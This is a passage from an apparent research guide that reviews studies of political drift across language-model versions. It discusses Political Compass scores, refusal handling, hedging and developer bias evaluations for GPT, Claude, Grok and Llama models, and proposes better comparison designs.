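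Their data show a problem for every study that starts with a left-leaning model. Random answers to the Compass average about zero, so a model at −6 will appear to move right if its answers become milder, less consistent or more dependent on the order of the options. A move to the right looks the same as a move towards the centre until the model passes the centre.

### Three reports of a move to the right

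The claim that ChatGPT is "turning right" comes from a 2025 study by Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu. *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that they collected 3,000 Political Compass responses from each model, using default settings and three accounts, and prevented earlier answers from influencing later ones. All the models scored in the libertarian-left quadrant, but the newer ones were further right within it. ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* lists the versions as GPT-3.5 snapshots from June and November 2023 and a GPT-4 snapshot from November.

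The choice of snapshots is a strength, especially the two of GPT-3.5, which come from the same product only five months apart. It is less clear whether each of the 3,000 responses per model was an answer to one statement, which would make about 48 complete tests, or a complete test, which would make 186,000 answers. Either way, the study has plenty of runs but only 62 items.

Liu and colleagues say that they controlled for language and user interaction, and that the shifts were not directly linked to changes in the training datasets. Outsiders can't verify the claim about the datasets because OpenAI doesn't publish them. Liu and colleagues also concede that they could not isolate every outside influence. Fine-tuning experiments by Kamal and colleagues suggest that the political stance of the November version of GPT-3.5 could have shifted without any change in how OpenAI handled politics.

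*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) extended the older comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. It reports clear political shifts between versions, and says newer models appear less left-leaning but still show progressive personality profiles. RC Trust (2026), a research centre with ties to the team, limits this claim to "some newer versions".

The study reports 4,000 generated answers. That total matches the design of the 2024 paper, which had five role settings, two questionnaires and 100 runs:

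$$4 \text{ models} \times 5 \text{ settings} \times 2 \text{ questionnaires} \times 100 \text{ runs} = 4{,}000.$$

If the number arose this way, each "answer" is a complete questionnaire, and only 400 are political questionnaires that a model answered without playing a role. The 2024 paper's four authors all worked on this one too, so where the two studies agree about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

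Aksoy and colleagues propose a framework close to the design in this guide, with dated model identifiers, several prompts for each questionnaire and statistical tests of the drift between versions. They add checks on how results from different questionnaires correlate and on how strongly a model reacts to an assigned role. They have published all their code, prompts and outputs, which makes the study easy to repeat. However, later models may train on the prompts, so a long-running program would also need unpublished items.

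*Changing Tunes*, a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, covers a shorter period in more detail. It put 200 questions on 12 political topics to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The models mostly stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right. The drift varied by topic and model, and the shifts often coincided with new versions. The models also hedged more over time.

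The increase in hedging makes the drift harder to interpret, because a left-leaning model that hedges more will appear to move right if hedged answers count as neutral.

The questions came from real regulatory changes, so they are relevant but become outdated quickly. A proposal in week 1 may be law by week 36. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* included questions that events should not affect, and a similar control would be useful here.

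The link between shifts and new versions also needs a comparison with chance. Suppose a provider releases three versions in 36 weeks, and a shift counts as coinciding with a release if it appears in the same week or the next. One in six randomly timed shifts would then coincide with a release. Still, the link is plausible. In Vasilyev's 30-day survey, most chatbots' scores drifted only slightly, and the exception was Mistral, which had changed its system.

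### Evidence of a move to the left, or of no change

In their April 2026 study, Levy Yeyati and colleagues also tested models named GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, but found a change in the opposite direction from the one Aksoy and colleagues report. GPT-5.2 scored furthest left of the three OpenAI models they tested, in both English and Spanish.

One reason may be that the model names referred to different systems. Weber and colleagues used a GPT-3.5 snapshot from March 2023, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues queried the undated name "gpt-3.5-turbo" in January 2026. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also averaged the scores over six conditions, five of them with assigned political identities.

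That averaging mixes a model's stance with its skill at playing roles. Across the six conditions, the English economic scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 points for GPT-3.5, 7.4 for GPT-4o and 5.4 for GPT-5.2. The two newer models evidently followed their roles much more closely, as GPT-4 did in the comparison by Weber and colleagues. Left-wing and right-wing roles might cancel out in the average, but not necessarily equally well in every version.

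GPT-3.5's economic score was −6.59 in the 2024 paper, −2.77 in the April study's English average, and −5.65 in the October follow-up, which used a neutral prompt. These estimates differ by up to 3.8 points, more than three times the shift that Weber and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

In that follow-up, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all scored about −5.7 in English, but this may be a result of the scoring weights rather than evidence of no change. A model that gives a mild left-wing answer to every economic item scores −6.0, so versions that rarely choose the "strongly" options will score close to that value, and the Compass may be unable to distinguish them.

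Refusals can't explain the April results, because at least 99.6 percent of the answers were usable in every model and language. The paper gives confidence intervals over items for the gaps between languages, but none for the shifts between versions. The researchers ran each condition only three times at temperature zero, but this matters less because the choice of items is a larger source of uncertainty. They argue that measured drift depends on the language and questionnaire, and the conflict with Aksoy and colleagues supports this. They don't claim to have found the models' true politics.

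Meta's models provide separate evidence of movement to the left. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) asked seven open-weight models to answer "yes", "neutral" or "no" to the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's best-known voting advice application, in German and English. They calculated how often each model agreed with each of the five main parties in the German parliament, converted those rates into a hypothetical seat allocation, and averaged the seats' left-right positions.

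All seven models were left of centre. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights were 9 percent of the way from the centre to the left end, those with 32 billion 14 percent, and the largest 22 percent. Llama 3 was 3 percentage points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size. Translating the statements moved a model by 3.5 points on average, slightly more than the difference between the two generations.

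A 3-point difference is very small on this measure. Suppose a model agrees with each party 60 percent of the time. If it changes one answer from "no" to "yes" on a statement that the three parties on the left support and the other two oppose, its score moves by about 2.6 points. The generation effect is roughly one changed answer out of 38, averaged over two pairs of models. The paper reports no repeated runs or margins of error. The effect of model size is more convincing because it is larger and appears across the whole set, though Exler and colleagues recommend a bigger sample.

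Unlike the others, their study used statements written for the 2025 election, after Meta had released both Llama 2 and Llama 3, so neither model could have trained on them. The weights are also still available, so anyone can repeat the comparison with more runs and formats. The result doesn't contradict a rightward shift at OpenAI, since two companies can move their models in opposite directions.

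### Comparisons that use consumer chatbots

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* examines whether chatbots moved to the right as politics in Washington changed. In 2025, the think tank's researchers gave the Political Compass and Pew's 16-question typology quiz to seven chatbots. They reused the prompt from David Rozado's 2024 study so that they could compare their Compass results with his. They found no meaningful change in the mainstream chatbots apart from Grok.

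Copying the prompt was a good way to keep the format constant, but Brookings gives no margin of error or smallest change of interest, so the result is closer to "undetermined" than to "equivalent". The researchers generated three answers to each question and used the most frequent one, which removes only some of the noise. If a model chooses one of two answers 60 percent of the time, the other will still be the most frequent of three 35 percent of the time. Brookings acknowledges that three answers are few, that keeping only the most common one hides inconsistency, and that single questions can't show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation.

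Grok moved right on the Compass, but Pew's quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". These results are compatible because the Compass result is a change from an earlier test, while Pew's is a position at one time, and a model can move right and still be left of centre. Brookings instead treats the difference as a sign of the quizzes' limits. The New York Times also found that Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions moved right between the May and July 2025 versions. Timoneda's later comparison of Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 found a large change, part of which was in which users got an answer.

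The clearest change in Anthropic's models was how often they refused. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the quiz questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused even after several reminders. When it did choose, it sometimes called its choice arbitrary, so its answers are poor evidence of a stance. The newer model looks very different on Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, where eWeek's *Anthropic* reports refusal rates of only 3 to 5 percent for Claude models. That test uses paired requests from opposite political sides, while the quizzes ask for the model's preferences. Sonnet 4.5 may be much less willing than Sonnet 4 to state a preference but no less willing to help with political questions.

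Tracking AI, a website that regularly gives chatbots the Political Compass test, comes closest to a public record of drift. Its founder, Lott, explains in *About TrackingAI* that the site shows monthly averages and lets visitors read the individual answers. He defends the Compass as a consistent basis for comparison, though not a complete measure of a chatbot's politics. He adds in *Frequently Asked Questions* that the test's questions haven't changed for decades, which makes comparisons over time easy.

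The weak point is how the site handles refusals. If a model refuses a question, the site asks it ten times. If the model refuses every time, the site marks the refusal and scores the model's most recent past answer. A new version can therefore be scored partly on its predecessor's answers. Suppose the new version has moved 0.30 to the right on every item but now refuses 30 percent of them. Its score will rise by only 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21, because the refused items keep their old scores.

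Asking ten times also hides how often a model refuses. A model that declines 80 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance of declining ten times in a row (0.8¹⁰), so the site would usually record an answer. Lott does label the reused answers and leaves them out of one of the site's comparisons. The site's political questions all come from the public Compass, although it keeps an unpublished set of questions for its IQ tests.

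An online commenter reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 was the furthest left of the current models on the Compass, while the older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. This would be the opposite of the trend Aksoy and colleagues describe. But the commenter gave no scores, dates or refusal counts, so the report isn't evidence of drift, though it is a reason to run a proper comparison.

### OpenAI's measurement of its own models

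Developers can compare their versions more easily than outsiders can, but they also choose the test. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It looked for five faults:

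- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a valid reason

The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower on bias than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so the improvement is about 0.03 to 0.04 points on the full scale. That could still be a substantial part of the possible improvement, because even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. OpenAI doesn't publish their score, but if it were 0.05, a fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would remove more than half of the avoidable bias. OpenAI also doesn't publish any margin of error.

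The score has no left–right direction. A model can improve by expressing fewer opinions of any kind, so the 30 percent reduction is compatible with a move right, a move left or no move. The test is more informative about the type of fault. Across OpenAI's models, the usual problems were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation, while refusals were rare. Strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

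OpenAI defends its approach by arguing that multiple-choice tests such as the Compass cover only a small part of everyday use. This is a fair criticism of most studies in this section. But OpenAI's grader may give higher scores to answers written in its own style, and the grading rules come from the same Model Spec that guides OpenAI's training. The company also says it built the evaluation to "test and train" its models. The improvement may therefore be smaller on prompts that OpenAI did not choose. Brookings objects that outsiders can't reproduce the test because OpenAI gives little detail about how it developed the prompts.

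OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That percentage is of all responses, including recipes and code, so the rate among political conversations must be higher.

OpenAI said it looked forward to sharing further results, but no later scores on the same prompts seem to be public, and results from other tests can't replace them. In Anthropic's test, GPT-5 scored 89 percent for even-handedness, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97 percent, according to eWeek. That single score doesn't show whether GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o. The Decoder reports that the Washington Post found GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. This doesn't refute OpenAI's figure, because the Post tested a later model in a different format.

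### The studies side by side

"Unknown" in this table means that the descriptions cited above leave the point open.

| Study | Versions pinned | Same items | Items held out | Refusals separated | Formats crossed | Errors over items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | No | No, over runs |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
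| Aksoy and colleagues | Yes | Probably | No | Unknown | Several prompts | Unknown |
| *Changing Tunes* | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues, April | No | Yes | No | Yes | Languages and roles | Only for language gaps |
| Exler and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not by design, but newer than Llama 2 and 3 | Unknown | Two languages | No |
| Brookings | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
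| Tracking AI | Unknown | Yes | No | Partly | No | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Unknown | Yes | Mostly unpublished | Yes | Five political slants | No |

The studies do best at keeping the items the same across versions. Six of the nine reuse the Compass, which makes this easy but means they share its flaws, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. None is known to have compared published items with a matching unpublished set, the best check on whether newer models had learned to handle the famous questions. None is known to have calculated how much the shift between versions would vary with the choice of items, so any small p-values they report may apply only to the particular statements they used.

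### Which findings survive

The best-supported finding is that most of the mainstream models in these studies score left of centre, in several languages and on questionnaires from different countries. This does not show whether their positions are changing.

Grok is the strongest case of a change between versions. Brookings, the New York Times and Timoneda asked different questions, and all found that later versions answered differently, mostly further to the right. They compared several pairs of versions, so their results can't be combined into one estimate of the size of the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's greater reluctance to answer quiz questions is also hard to dismiss, because Brookings saw it in both quizzes and after repeated reminders. This is a change in engagement, and its size probably depends on the format.

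The data on OpenAI's models support a narrower claim than the headlines make. GPT-4 gave milder answers than GPT-3.5, which could account for most of its apparent move to the right. The increased hedging in *Changing Tunes* and the lower bias scores that OpenAI reports for GPT-5 fit a longer trend towards less opinionated answers, but the three sources measure different things, so this trend is a hypothesis to test. The evidence doesn't establish a general move to the right or left from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2.

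Researchers could resolve part of the dispute with existing data. They could rescore the published answers from Weber and colleagues and from Aksoy and colleagues using only the direction of each answer, ignoring its strength. If the shift disappeared, that would mean the newer models had become milder without changing sides. Researchers could also calculate the errors across items and see which shifts remained clear.

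New data would also help. Until GPT-4o leaves OpenAI's API in January 2027, researchers can give it and current models the same new survey items on the same days, in several formats and without assigning roles.
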